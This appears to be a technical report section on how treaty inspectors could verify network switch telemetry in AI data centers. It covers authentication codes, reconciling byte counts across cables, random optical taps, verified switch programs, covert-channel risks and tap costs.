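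Under a treaty, one administration still runs all the switches, but the records are now read by an inspector who suspects that administration. Network engineers usually worry about an intruder who has taken over one or two switches. An inspector has to consider that a dishonest owner may control every switch, and most published defenses were not designed for that.

Some records may contain altered values, and others may be missing. The records may also all be accurate but cover only part of the network. Cryptography deals mainly with altered values.

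### What an authentication code proves

An authentication code is a short value that a switch calculates from a record and a secret key. Anyone with the same key can repeat the calculation, and the result will differ if the record has changed. A digital signature serves the same purpose, but the switch signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

In a dispute, the host could claim that the inspector had fabricated a record protected by an authentication code, because anyone who can check such a code can also create one. An inspector who has only the public key cannot create a signature, so a signed record is better evidence to show other governments. But signatures take much more computation, so a switch is more likely to sign one summary per minute than a record for every packet.

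*Integrity Protection of In Situ Operations, Administration, and Maintenance (IOAM) Data Fields* (Brockners, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) proposes authentication codes for IOAM records. The IETF was considering whether to approve the proposal as a standard in spring 2026, and it was still a draft in July.

The first switch adds a 12-byte nonce to the packet and calculates a 16-byte code from its key, the nonce and its record. Each later switch includes the code it received in its own calculation, then replaces that code with the new one. With three switches, the calculations are:

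*C*₁ = GMAC(key 1, nonce, header fields and record 1)

*C*₂ = GMAC(key 2, nonce, *C*₁ and record 2)

*C*₃ = GMAC(key 3, nonce, *C*₂ and record 3)

GMAC is a standard way to calculate authentication codes with the AES cipher. The packet arrives with the three records and only the last code, *C*₃. A computer called the Validator, which has all three keys, repeats the calculations in order and compares its last result with *C*₃. If anyone changed record 1 along the way, the Validator's results will differ from that point on, and the last one will not match *C*₃. Each switch has its own key, so a compromised switch can falsify its own record but cannot alter another switch's record without detection.

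The protection adds 32 bytes to a packet, however many switches it crosses. The earlier five-switch IOAM example would grow from 128 bytes to 160. A separate nonce and code for each switch would add about 140 bytes instead.

The nonce contains a counter that never repeats under the same key, so the Validator can detect an old record attached to a new packet. Switches must also omit their record if they have already received the packet's nonce. A switch can track only a limited range of nonces, which determines how much reordering it can tolerate. Reordering is normal in a Spectrum-X network, so the last leaf switch would need a wide range to avoid leaving many legitimate packets unrecorded.

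### What the code leaves open

The draft protects records only while they are in a packet. It excludes IOAM's direct-export option, in which each switch sends its own report, and leaves the security of exported records to other documents. An inspector who chose INT-XD, the mode best suited to RoCE, would therefore need a separate way to authenticate the reports. The draft also doesn't protect against the removal of a packet's entire IOAM header or against deliberate delays, so missing records and misleading latencies remain possible.

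A larger problem is that the method depends on each switch's key staying secret. If the host can read the keys in its own switches, it can calculate every code itself. Even if the host can't read a key, a switch that miscounts will produce a valid code for the wrong count. A valid code or signature shows which key authenticated the record and that the record hasn't changed since. To show that the switch measured correctly, the inspector would need reliable attestation of the forwarding program or an independent measurement.

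Signatures would still prevent the host from revising its records later. Suppose each switch sends the inspector a signed hash of its counters every minute. By the time the host learns which counters the inspector has checked, it is too late to change them.

### The cost of authentication

Brockners and colleagues report no measured speeds for their method. They warn that it adds work for every packet and could overload a device. They suggest applying it to only part of the traffic and sharing the validation among several computers.

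Singh and colleagues cite an AES program that runs at 7.37 gigabits per second with the key length that the IOAM draft recommends. The comparison below uses this speed to estimate how much processing GMAC would need, but it is only approximate because GMAC uses AES differently.

| Records from a 102.4 Tb/s switch at full load | Data per second | Share of the AES program's speed |
|---|---|---|
| A report on every packet | 2.4 terabits | More than 300 times too much |
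| A report on one packet in 65,536 | 37 megabits | 0.5 percent |
| Byte counts for every port, every 10 milliseconds | 3 megabits | 0.04 percent |

A programmable switch could therefore probably authenticate the counters and samples recommended earlier, but not a record of every packet. The actual overhead on a current AI switch is unconfirmed. A fixed-function chip could not run the AES program, so the switch's ordinary processor would have to create the authentication codes. That processor runs the host's control plane, where the host could most easily interfere.

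### Proof of transit

Proof of transit is meant to show that a packet passed through every switch on a planned route. The IOAM standard reserves 16 bytes for it, half for a number that identifies the packet and half for a running total that the switches update.

*Proof of Transit* (Brockners, Bhandari and colleagues, 2020) calculates the total with a method derived from Shamir's secret sharing. Three points determine a parabola, so for a route with three switches, a central controller chooses a secret parabola and gives each switch one point on it. Each switch uses its point and a random number in the packet to calculate what to add to the running total. The total matches the value the verifier expects only if all three switches contribute.

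This design never became a standard. In September 2021, *Secdir last call review of draft-ietf-sfc-proof-of-transit-08*, Huitema's security review for the IETF, reported serious issues with the cryptography and recommended asking specialists for a different algorithm. Replying on the same mailing list, the draft's editor argued that Shamir's method is well known and that the draft does not modify it. The draft, by Brockners and colleagues, has since expired.

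*In situ Proof of Transit for Path Aware Programmable Networks* (2023) combines secret sharing with a routing system in which each packet carries a number that specifies its whole route. Liu (2024) proposes another proof-of-transit method in *draft-liu-vcpot* and notes that the IETF had not yet standardized one that was both secure and efficient.

Even a secure version would work poorly in an AI cluster. The controller must know the route in advance, but Spectrum-X switches choose a port for each packet as it arrives. The proof also applies only to packets that carry it, so it can't show whether other packets traveled elsewhere. And a host that runs the controller knows all the secrets, so it can calculate a correct total without sending the packet along the route.

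### Matching the two ends of a cable

A cable has a switch port or network card at each end, and both count the same traffic. The traffic sent from one end should match the traffic received at the other, apart from packets damaged on the way. Inside an ordinary switch, the bytes received should equal the bytes sent plus the bytes dropped, apart from a small amount still waiting in queues. An inspector can use these two rules to compare counts from many devices without assuming that any one device's counts are accurate.

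Suppose leaf switch A sends data through spine switch B to leaf switch C. The table gives invented totals for one minute, in gigabytes, with no other traffic on these links.

| Switch | Received | Dropped | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf A | 600.0 | 0.2 | 599.8 |
| Spine B | 540.0 | 0.0 | 540.0 |
| Leaf C | 599.8 | 0.0 | 599.8 |

Each row is consistent. For leaf A, for example, 600.0 − 0.2 = 599.8. But the rows don't agree with each other:

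Cable from A to B: 599.8 sent − 540.0 received = 59.8 GB missing

Cable from B to C: 540.0 sent − 599.8 received = 59.8 GB too much

Both mismatches involve spine B, so its counts are probably wrong. Its own row balances, which would not happen if its received total were the only wrong count.

False figures from spine B would pass the check only if leaf A and leaf C reported the same error for the same minute. The leaves' totals would then disagree with the totals from the servers' network cards, unless the cards were wrong too. The check is therefore good at exposing a single faulty or altered switch. A host that controls every device could still produce false but consistent figures, so the inspector needs at least one independent measurement along the route.

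Byte counts can differ for legitimate reasons. INT-MD adds bytes to a packet inside the switch, packet trimming removes them, and some counters include parts of the Ethernet frame that others leave out. If a switch adds gradients together, as with NVIDIA's SHARP, the counts at the two ends of each cable should still match, but the totals entering and leaving the switch will not.

### Clocks, network cards and power

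Two switches rarely start a measurement at exactly the same moment. A 400-gigabit link can carry 50 kilobytes in a microsecond and 50 megabytes in a millisecond, so clock errors produce honest mismatches of about these sizes:

| Clock difference | Possible mismatch | Share of a full 10-millisecond window | Share of a full minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond (typical of PTP) | 50 kilobytes | 0.01 percent | Negligible |
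| 1 millisecond (typical of NTP) | 50 megabytes | 10 percent | 0.002 percent |

The inspector can largely avoid this problem by comparing running totals. A full link carries about 4.3 petabytes in a day, but a one-millisecond clock difference shifts each reading by at most 50 megabytes. A missing gigabyte would stand out even on switches without PTP. Running totals are therefore better than short windows for detecting false counts, though short windows are useful for finding the rhythm of a training job.

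Timestamps are only a weak check on individual packets, because a small clock error can make a packet appear to arrive before it left. Brockners and colleagues also warn that an attack on the system that synchronizes the clocks can corrupt every timestamp. The host normally runs that system, so agreement between its clocks is not independent evidence.

The network cards' byte counts should match those of the leaf switches. This check is most useful when different companies made the cards and the switches, because they are then less likely to share an error. However, the host owns the cards as well as the switches, and it runs the software that reads the cards.

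Power measurements can come from the inspector's own equipment, such as the probe that Gargiulo and Kulp placed around a chip's power cables. If several thousand chips alternate between heavy calculation and gradient exchange every 10 seconds, the power readings and traffic counters should show the same rhythm. If the power readings show a group of chips working in step but the switch records show almost no traffic between them, the mismatch would need an explanation. Power readings can't confirm a byte count, however, because chips can calculate for a long time without sending anything.

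### Checking random links with independent taps

More directly, the inspector can count the traffic on a link and compare the total with the host's records. On a fiber link, an optical splitter could send a copy of the traffic to the inspector's device for counting.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps of this kind for the connections between a data center and the outside world. A second splitter gives the host a copy of everything the inspector's device sends out, so the host can confirm that the device discloses only the agreed hashes. Cankaya and colleagues leave taps inside the compute network to later work. We infer that their method could check switch counters there, though the paper does not show this; counting bytes is simpler than hashing the contents of the traffic.

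The inspector doesn't need to check every link all the time. Consider one link during one period, such as a minute, as a single link interval. If a fraction *f* of all link intervals have false records and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the link intervals are false and the inspector makes 300 checks,

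1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The result does not depend on the size of the cluster. The table gives the chance for other values.

| False link intervals | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 percent | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 percent | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01 percent | 1% | 3% | 26% |

A large hidden training job would be easy to find this way. The 32,768-card cluster described earlier also has 32,768 links between its leaf and spine switches. If a hidden job used 4,096 of those links for a whole month and the host falsified their records throughout, the records for 12.5 percent of the link intervals would be false. The inspector would need 23 random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a false record. If the job lasted a single day, the inspector would need about 720 checks spread over the month for the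 same chance.

Shorter intervals can also require more checks. In the example of the 70-billion-parameter model, each chip could send its gradients in 86 milliseconds of a 10-second step. With 10-millisecond intervals, fewer than 1 percent of the job's link intervals would contain gradient traffic, and the inspector would need about 2,700 checks to find the month-long job. With one-minute intervals, every interval would contain about six gradient exchanges, so 23 checks would again be enough.

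### Conditions for the formula

The formula assumes that the host cannot predict which links the inspector will check. Because the inspector has to count traffic as it passes, the host must not be able to see which links have an active counter. This requirement affects where the taps go. The host must also submit its records before it learns which links the inspector chose, and the signed hashes described above would meet this requirement.

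The host may worry that the inspector will concentrate on its most sensitive links. Cankaya and colleagues describe a coin-flip protocol that could prevent this by picking links at random. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them into a result that neither could have chosen alone. But the two sides could safely pick a link this way only after the records were final, so every link that might be picked would need a counter already running.

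The checks must also be independent. An inspector who watches one link for 300 consecutive minutes gets 300 readings but samples only one link. In the example of the month-long job, the chance that this link belongs to the hidden job is 12.5 percent, however long the inspector watches.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If it detects only half of them, the effective fraction of false intervals falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the chance of detection after 300 checks falls from 95 percent to 78 percent. Repeating a flawed check wouldn't help if the flaw always hid the same kind of false record.

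Finally, the inspector must draw links from a complete list. The optical method can't cover copper cables, which often connect servers to their leaf switch. Traffic between two servers on the same leaf switch may cross only copper, so a tap on the fiber above the switch would miss it. For this traffic, the inspector would have to rely on the switch, the network cards and the power readings.

### Telling faults from cheating

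Equipment in an honest cluster will sometimes fail a check, because switches restart and lose their counts, technicians replace cables, and software has bugs. If 1 percent of checks in an honest cluster produce a mismatch, an inspector who makes 300 checks should expect about three mismatches and has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A single mismatch would therefore be almost worthless as evidence of cheating.

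The inspector could instead set a threshold above the expected number of faults. If the host also falsified 1 percent of the records, the inspector would expect about six mismatches in 300 checks instead of three. The table shows how well different plans would distinguish an honest host from this dishonest one.

| Checks | Honest mismatches | Threshold for an accusation | Honest host accused | Dishonest host caught |
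|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 7 mismatches | About 3% | About 40% |
| 3,000 | 1 percent | 42 mismatches | About 2% | About 99% |
| 300 | 0.01 percent | 1 mismatch | About 3% | About 95% |

The inspector can improve the odds by making more checks or reducing honest mismatches. Cutting honest mismatches from 1 percent to 0.01 percent helps nearly as much as making ten times as many checks. The parties could measure the rate of honest mismatches during a trial period, as Cankaya suggests, but a host might try to make its equipment look less reliable than it is. Tests on identical switches in a neutral laboratory would help guard against this.

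The pattern of mismatches also gives evidence of their cause. A clock error moves bytes from one interval to the next, so a shortfall in one minute is followed by an excess in another, and the running total stays correct. Hidden traffic would make the host's records consistently lower than the inspector's. Damaged packets can also cause a lasting shortfall, but the receiving port should record them as errors, and they should become less common after technicians replace the cable or its optical module.

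Missing reports are harder to interpret. IOAM can number the packets in a group so that the receiver can detect losses, duplicates and reordering, and INT reports have their own sequence numbers. A gap shows how many records are missing but not why, and there will be no gap if the switch never created the record. To leave the host little to gain from losing records, a treaty could set an allowance for missing records and count each missing minute beyond it as if the link had been full, which is 3 terabytes at 400 gigabits per second.

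An inspector who finds a mismatch could begin without accusing the host of anything, by checking the same link again, comparing the records at both ends, and asking for a replacement switch while experts from both sides examine the old one. If the mismatch continues with the new switch, a faulty part is a less likely explanation. The inspector still could not tell from the counts alone whether someone deliberately altered the records or a software error affected every switch of that model.

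### What these checks would miss

If two servers communicate over a cable that isn't on the inspector's list and touches no monitored device, every monitored switch can still report its own traffic accurately. The totals at both ends of each listed cable will match, and random taps on those cables will match the switches' records. In the formula, *f* is zero, so even a million checks would not detect the traffic on the unlisted cable.

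Cankaya and colleagues' design also depends on physical monitoring. They assume that monitoring the building forces all traffic through their device, and they don't try to solve the problem of secret communication equipment. For switch records, an inspector would need to compare the cabling map with the cables in the building and count the network ports on every server.

Power readings offer some protection, because chips use electricity whatever route their data takes. If the power use of 4,096 chips followed the regular pattern of a training job while the switches recorded no matching traffic, the inspector would have good reason to search for another connection. But a legitimate job confined to one large pod could produce the same readings by using the scale-up network.

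Byte counts also can't confirm queue lengths or delays, since the same number of bytes can pass through a switch with long queues or short ones. The inspector could check the delay by placing taps on both sides of a switch and timing individual packets with one independent clock. Without such a test, conclusions that depend on queue data deserve less confidence than those based on traffic totals.

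## Could a host accept an inspector's program in its switches?

A host could reasonably accept a small inspector program that counts traffic but cannot redirect or drop it, if the host compiles the program itself and can check its reports before they leave the building. Researchers have built many of the necessary safeguards on Tofino chips and network cards, but not on the fastest switches in today's AI clusters. Separate taps would avoid running an inspector's code in the network, but their estimated cost is up to about 1.5 percent of the data center's price, and they cannot easily cover copper links.

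### What an outage would cost

A Tofino pipeline runs one program, so the inspector's counting code would have to be in the same program as the host's forwarding code. Khashab and colleagues, who built SwitchVM to separate programs on one switch, point out that the chip has no mechanism for keeping them apart. A bug in any part can disrupt all the traffic through the switch.

For a rough idea of the cost, consider the 32,768-card cluster from the earlier examples. Cankaya puts the price of an H100 data center at about $12 million for every 256 chips, including the building, so this one would cost about $1.54 billion. Spread over four years, that is

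$1.54 billion ÷ 35,000 hours ≈ $44,000 per hour.

A training job that saves a checkpoint every hour could also lose up to an hour of work. The potential loss is greater for a cluster that serves users. Cankaya's example of 256 chips earning $100,000 per day implies revenue of more than $500,000 per hour for the whole cluster.

One extra stoppage a month would hardly matter to a large training run, since Meta's training of Llama 3 stopped about eight times a day. A bug that could make all 384 switches fail at once, such as a counter that overflows after 30 days, would be much worse.

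The host can limit this risk by introducing the program gradually. In a cluster with four network planes, it could load the program on one plane's switches and wait a month before loading it on the others. The network cards already avoid failed links, so a program that stopped those switches would reduce the network's capacity by about a quarter.

The host should also keep the right to remove the program immediately. It could abuse this right to hide traffic, but the allowance for missing records described earlier would limit what it gained.

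### What researchers have proved about switch programs

Testing can miss a fault that only one packet in billions triggers. A mathematical proof can cover every possible packet, so it is useful against faults planted deliberately as well as accidental ones.

Wang and colleagues at Princeton University proved in 2024 that two Tofino programs behave correctly. They used Coq, software that checks each step of a proof. The host and the inspector can each run Coq on their own computers, so neither has to trust the person who wrote the proof.

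One of the two programs is the sampler mentioned earlier. The ingress stages add a sample header to every 1,024th packet and signal the traffic manager to duplicate it. The egress stages then remove the sample header from the original and the ordinary headers from the duplicate. The original continues to its destination, and the duplicate goes to the monitoring system.

An inspector would want proof that the sample is correct, and a host would want proof that the original packet leaves unchanged. Wang and colleagues' method can prove both because it covers the parser, the match-action stages and the traffic manager's settings together.

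The method also found a bug that no test would have revealed. The programmer had forgotten to give a field a starting value. The current compiler happened to set it to zero, so the program worked, but a later version could have set it to any value.

The proofs depend on a model of Tofino that Wang and colleagues derived from the manufacturer's documents. They modeled the packet-copying engine fully, but only some functions of other parts, such as the packet generator. If the chip differs from its documentation, or the compiler doesn't follow the rules of the language, the proofs may not hold. They also cannot show which program the host has loaded.

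Such proofs have become easier to produce. In *VeriLucid*, Sonchack, Zave and Rexford (2026) describe a language in which the programmer writes the program and its intended behavior together, and software looks for the proof. They used it to verify a compact record of recently seen items, which a firewall might use to recognize replies. This took a tenth as many lines of code as with the tool that Wang and colleagues built on, and required no handwritten proofs.

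Sonchack and colleagues also checked TurboFlow, a system for producing traffic records in switches. They proved that its published code was incorrect and designed a fix. A host would therefore have good reason to demand a proof even for a program that experts had written and reviewed.

VeriLucid programs still pass through a translator and two compilers before they reach a Tofino chip. The Princeton work offers no equivalent for Broadcom's NPL chips, Cisco's Silicon One or NVIDIA's Spectrum. The verified examples are also much smaller than a complete switch program. The standard P4 example, switch.p4, has more than 6,000 lines (Neves, Huffaker and colleagues, 2021, *Dynamic Property Enforcement in Programmable Data Planes*).

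### Guards around the inspector's code

A host could guard against the inspector's code instead of proving the whole program correct. Neves and colleagues built P4box, which does this with monitors, short pieces of P4 code that run before and after the code they guard. P4box inserts the monitors during compilation, so the guarded code can't skip them or change their variables.

One type of monitor saves a packet's headers before the guarded code runs, checks afterwards whether they have changed, and can restore the originals if they have. Another checks the output port and can stop a packet from leaving through one that isn't allowed. A third works in the parser and can hide confidential parts of the packet from the guarded code. With these monitors, a host could prevent an inspector's program from reading payloads or sending packets through ports that aren't allowed. The host would also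 need to check any request the program makes to the traffic manager for extra copies of a packet.

Neves and colleagues tested P4box on a programmable network card, using a 10-gigabit stream of the smallest packets. Four kinds of checks together added less than 5 microseconds of delay. Ordinary routing ran as fast as before, but a program that divided traffic among servers lost about 9 percent of its speed.

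Five microseconds per switch would be a serious delay in an AI cluster, where Spectrum-X delivers 99 percent of packets within a total of about 9 microseconds. But the card's small processors slow down when they have more work. On a pipeline chip such as Tofino, a monitor that fits would use stages and memory without reducing throughput. This is an inference from the chip's design, since Neves and colleagues did not test P4box on a switch chip.

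The monitors themselves can contain mistakes, but they are short enough to check automatically. Neves and colleagues checked each of theirs for all possible inputs in less than a second. P4box cannot prevent errors that arise when several packets use the same memory at once, and it cannot control settings outside the P4 program.

SwitchVM separates programs more completely. Khashab and colleagues wrote it in P4 for Tofino 1, and it interprets small programs from different users. Each user's program has its own area of memory. The switch's operator controls a table that sets whether each program may run, read information about the switch or redirect packets. A host could therefore allow an inspector's program to count packets but not to drop or redirect them.

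In one test, Khashab and colleagues ran four small programs alongside ordinary traffic on a fully loaded 3.2-terabit switch and found no measurable interference. In another, they added and then removed 30,000 users without disturbing the other traffic. Adding or replacing a program only changes table entries, so it doesn't interrupt traffic. These tests are weaker evidence of safety than a proof would be.

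This separation takes up a lot of the chip. SwitchVM uses all 12 stages of Tofino 1, and each small program can perform at most 16 arithmetic operations and 16 memory operations in one pass. The memory is divided into 16 parts that each hold about 45,000 numbers. The earlier byte-counting program needs 131,072 counters, so it would need at least three of these parts.

The small programs also can't read a packet's ordinary headers, which an inspector would need for the addresses and packet length, unless the operator extends SwitchVM's P4 code. Although SwitchVM protects the host from the inspector's code, it gives the inspector no protection from the host, which controls the permissions table and could use it to stop the counting program without changing the program's code.

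### Keeping secrets out of the reports

An accurate report can reveal more than the host wants to disclose, such as the size of a model, how the host divides it among chips or how busy a customer is. The parties can reduce this by choosing what the program reports. Totals for each port hide most of how the model is divided, but they are weaker evidence about the computation. Leaving out the front-end network would protect most information about customers.

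The host could also keep the detailed records on site and send the inspector only their hashes. The inspector would later choose some records to be examined inside the data center. For captured network traffic, Cankaya proposes examining them on at least three computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. An answer is released only if all the computers produce it, and it reveals as little as possible. The same method could check counter records against a declaration.

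A plain hash would not hide a byte count, however. A 400-gigabit link can carry at most 500 million bytes in 10 milliseconds, so an inspector could hash all 500 million possible counts and find the one that matches. A modern graphics card could do this in about a second. The host should add a long random number to each set of counts before hashing it, and reveal that number only when the inspector asks to examine the set.

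Deliberate leaks are harder to detect. Suppose a malicious program changes the last bit of each byte count to carry part of a secret message. No count would be wrong by more than one byte. With 65,536 counts per pipeline, four pipelines and 100 windows per second, the hidden message could be

65,536 × 4 × 100 ≈ 26 megabits per second.

At that rate, 140 gigabytes, the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, would take about 12 hours. The program can read only the beginning of each packet, so it could not easily collect a complete model. But even fragments of weights or users' text could be valuable.

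As described earlier, Cankaya's design for network taps gives the host a copy of every hash that the inspector's device sends out. Three further steps guard against hidden channels:

1. The host recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with the device's output.
2. A gateway under the host's control converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. The gateway sends the hashes in batches or at random times, so their timing can't carry a message either.
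3. Another splitter returns the gateway's output to the inspector's device, which checks that the host has not changed it.

If the gateway holds each batch until the host has finished its comparison, the host can stop a suspicious report before it leaves. Even then, a malicious device could send one bit of information by deliberately producing a wrong hash. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on a limit for such faults and investigate if it is exceeded.

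A similar gateway could protect reports from a switch program. The host could easily read the reports because they would already pass through its equipment, but it could not recalculate every count without storing information about every packet. It could instead check randomly chosen ports. Recording the first 70 bytes of every packet on a 400-gigabit port for one second would take about 830 megabytes. The host could count the bytes in this recording and compare the result with the program's report. A program that often changed the last bit of its counts would soon fail this test.

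This works for byte counts because they have only one right answer, but the host can't reproduce the last digits of a queue length or a time in nanoseconds. Cankaya leaves timestamps out of the taps' output for this reason, and both parties record when the hashes arrive. A host would have similar grounds to refuse detailed latency and queue data, or to insist on rounding them heavily.

The host should also insist that the program sign its reports instead of encrypting them, because the host can't check a report it can't read. Some signature methods include a random number, which could hide a message, so the parties should choose a method that allows only one valid signature for each report.

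### Sabotage during a conflict

A program that worked correctly for years could contain a trigger that makes it drop packets on a certain date or when a particular value appears in a header. A host would worry about this most if the inspector's government might become an enemy. On the front-end network, an outsider might be able to send the trigger in an ordinary request.

A proof that the program forwards every packet correctly would rule out such a trigger in the P4 code, because it would have to cover the date and header value. A guard that stops the inspector's code from dropping or redirecting packets would add protection if the proof depended on a mistaken assumption. The host could also reduce the risk by giving the inspector no remote access to the switches and loading every update itself.

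Neither safeguard would protect the host from a trigger in the chip. But a host that buys foreign switches already accepts this risk. A Chinese data center with American switch chips, for example, has to trust the chip maker whether or not it runs an inspector's program. The program would add a smaller risk, which the host can assess by reading the source code.

The reports could also have military value, since they might show which buildings are doing the most important work and when. The host could delay the reports by days or weeks to make them less useful for planning an attack, but this would also give the host more time to exploit a violation before the inspector noticed.

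### How nuclear inspectors share equipment

Nuclear inspectors have faced similar problems for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, sometimes shares instruments with a regional inspectorate or a plant's operator. Joint use saves space and money, but the IAEA must still be able to reach its own conclusions. It can protect an instrument with seals, have it sign data close to the sensor, and test it with reference materials.

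The host could collect the switch telemetry, with independent taps checking it at random. This would follow the same pattern, because the host would own most of the equipment but the inspector could still test the records.

Inspecting a nuclear warhead is harder because its design is secret. Researchers have therefore developed information barriers, which measure a warhead's radiation inside a closed system and show only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such barriers between 1996 and 2002, and the United Kingdom and Norway later built one together.

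The host wants to be sure that the barrier reveals only the light, and the inspector wants to be sure that the light is correct. If either side has the device to itself before the measurement, the other may suspect tampering. One common proposal is to build several identical devices. The inspector picks some at random to measure the warhead and takes others away to examine. The host keeps the ones used on the warhead, because they might contain secret data.

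This proposal could work for a small monitoring device or a switch at a narrow point in the network. If every unit shares a hidden flaw, though, it has the same weakness as the random teardown described earlier.

Cankaya concludes that after three decades of work, nuclear verification researchers have not produced mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple custom chips. He also cites a way to sabotage a chip during manufacture that adds no circuits and is almost impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. Researchers at Princeton tried to avoid this problem by building an information barrier with the 6502, a 1970s processor whose makers could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads. It also has only a few thousand transistors, whereas a modern switch chip has billions.

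Cankaya therefore wants the parties to share only parts without digital logic, such as optical splitters, and lets each side check the other's results on its own processors. A program on the host's switch can't meet this standard, because the inspector has no processor of its own where the measurement is made.

The byte-counting program also reports more and runs longer than an information barrier. The barrier produces one answer from a measurement that may take minutes or hours, and inspectors can then remove it. The program produces 210 megabytes per second and would stay in the network for years. A host would more readily accept a program that kept its counts on site and reported only whether traffic had exceeded an agreed limit.

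### Separate taps

Cankaya estimates the cost of taps for two places: the connections between the data center and the outside world, and the networks inside it.

At the edge, his example is a group of 256 chips that writes 385,000 tokens per second. Each token travels in a message of about 250 bytes, so the group sends about 0.77 gigabits per second. A data center with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic, then adds up the equipment:

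150 processors × $5,000 + 300 optical modules × $450 = $885,000

This is slightly less than 0.01 percent of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates at $9.3 billion. Cankaya had no data on the real mix of traffic at a data center's edge, but the large allowance makes the estimate fairly robust.

These edge taps are active, meaning traffic passes through them and they can delay or clean it. A failed tap could therefore cut the data center off from its users, and a malicious one could alter messages. To guard against alteration, Cankaya proposes putting passive splitters on both sides of the tap so that the host can compare what goes in with what comes out. To guard against failure, the taps would need spare parts and would have to be at least as reliable as the network.

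Recording all the traffic inside the data center would be impractical, so Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every fiber between groups of chips and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a processor. For a group of 256 chips, this would cost about $25,000, or 0.2 percent of the group's $12 million price. If the existing optical modules are unsuitable for splitting, replacing them could raise the total to about 1.5 percent. For a data center the size of Colossus 1, the system would cost about $19 million to $140 million.

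Taps on the storage network would cost extra. Cankaya's main estimate is 0.3 to 0.5 percent, but his detailed calculation gives 0.6 to 0.75 percent. All these figures cover only the cost of parts, not the guards, cameras and seals needed to stop the host from routing traffic around the taps.

Passive splitters can't change the host's data, but they take some of the light. Cankaya warns that even a splitter that diverts 10 percent would noticeably increase link failures across a large cluster. He considers such splitters feasible on the single-mode fiber that usually connects groups of chips, but not on standard cabling made from the cheaper multimode fiber often used within a group. A host could therefore object that taps, like a switch program, might interrupt training.

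The supply of optical switches is another obstacle. Epoch AI projects 100 million H100-equivalent chips for 2027, and equipping them would take about 390,000 switches. Cankaya cites an industry estimate that about 10,000 were made in 2023 and a forecast of more than 50,000 in 2029. He therefore expects a treaty to begin with taps at the edge and add the other taps over months or years.

### Altered switch chips for copper links

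For copper links, Cankaya suggests that manufacturers alter switch chips, such as NVIDIA's NVSwitch, to copy a sample of their traffic to an extra output. The added circuit would be about as complex as the ones manufacturers include for testing. It would take little space and would not delay the original traffic.

The copies would contain payloads, so the output would need the same hashing and checking as a fiber tap's output. The inspector would still have to trust the maker to copy the traffic accurately, and the host would have to trust the maker not to include a hidden way to leak data.

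Another option is to alter a retimer, a small chip that cleans up and repeats the signal on a copper link. This would require help from the retimer's maker instead of the switch maker. Current retimers for such fast signals each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, and newer ones may add more. Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and complex, with at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

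### Four arrangements compared

The arrangements differ most in whose equipment takes the measurement. In the table, "leaf links" are the cables, often copper, that connect servers to leaf switches.

| Arrangement | Copper links | Who could falsify records | Who could harm the host | Vendor cooperation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry collected by the host | Leaf links; for scale-up links, only the totals that the maker provides | The host or the switch maker | Almost nobody new, though reports may reveal secrets | None beyond existing functions | Mainly storage and staff; no published estimate |
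| Inspector program on the host's switch | Leaf links; no scale-up links unless their switches are programmable | The host or the switch maker | The inspector, through an outage, a leak or sabotage | A compiler and, for reliable proof of the loaded program, probably a new chip | Little new hardware if the switches are programmable; no published estimate |
| Switch or altered chip supplied for inspection | Leaf and scale-up links, if the maker alters both kinds of switch | Mainly the supplier; the host if it can tamper with the switch | The supplier, and the inspector if it controls the extra output | Essential for an altered chip | No published estimate; at least a year before manufacture of an altered chip |
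| Separate taps | None with passive splitters; possible with altered retimers | The inspector, though the host can check its output; the host if it routes traffic around the taps | The inspector, mainly through active taps or leaks; passive splitters may cause link failures | None for fiber; essential for retimers | Under 0.01 percent of data center cost at the edge; about 0.2 to 1.5 percent inside |

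Host-collected telemetry is the easiest arrangement for a host to accept, and random taps would make the telemetry much harder to falsify. For most large clusters in 2026, this combination looks more practical than an inspector's program. It would cover the leaf links and give the inspector an independent check on the fiber above them.

An inspector's program would be most useful where the host's switches can't already count the traffic between each pair of servers. The host could accept it most easily at a chokepoint between groups of chips. It could keep spare switches there, already loaded with its own program, so that a fault in the inspector's program would cause only a short interruption.

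A supplied switch could also work at such a point. If it received only copies of the traffic, its failure would not stop the cluster, but the inspector would have to confirm that the copies were complete. An altered chip would give the most direct evidence of work inside a large copper-connected rack or pod. If an agreement depended on such a chip, the chip maker would have to consent before either government could promise to comply.
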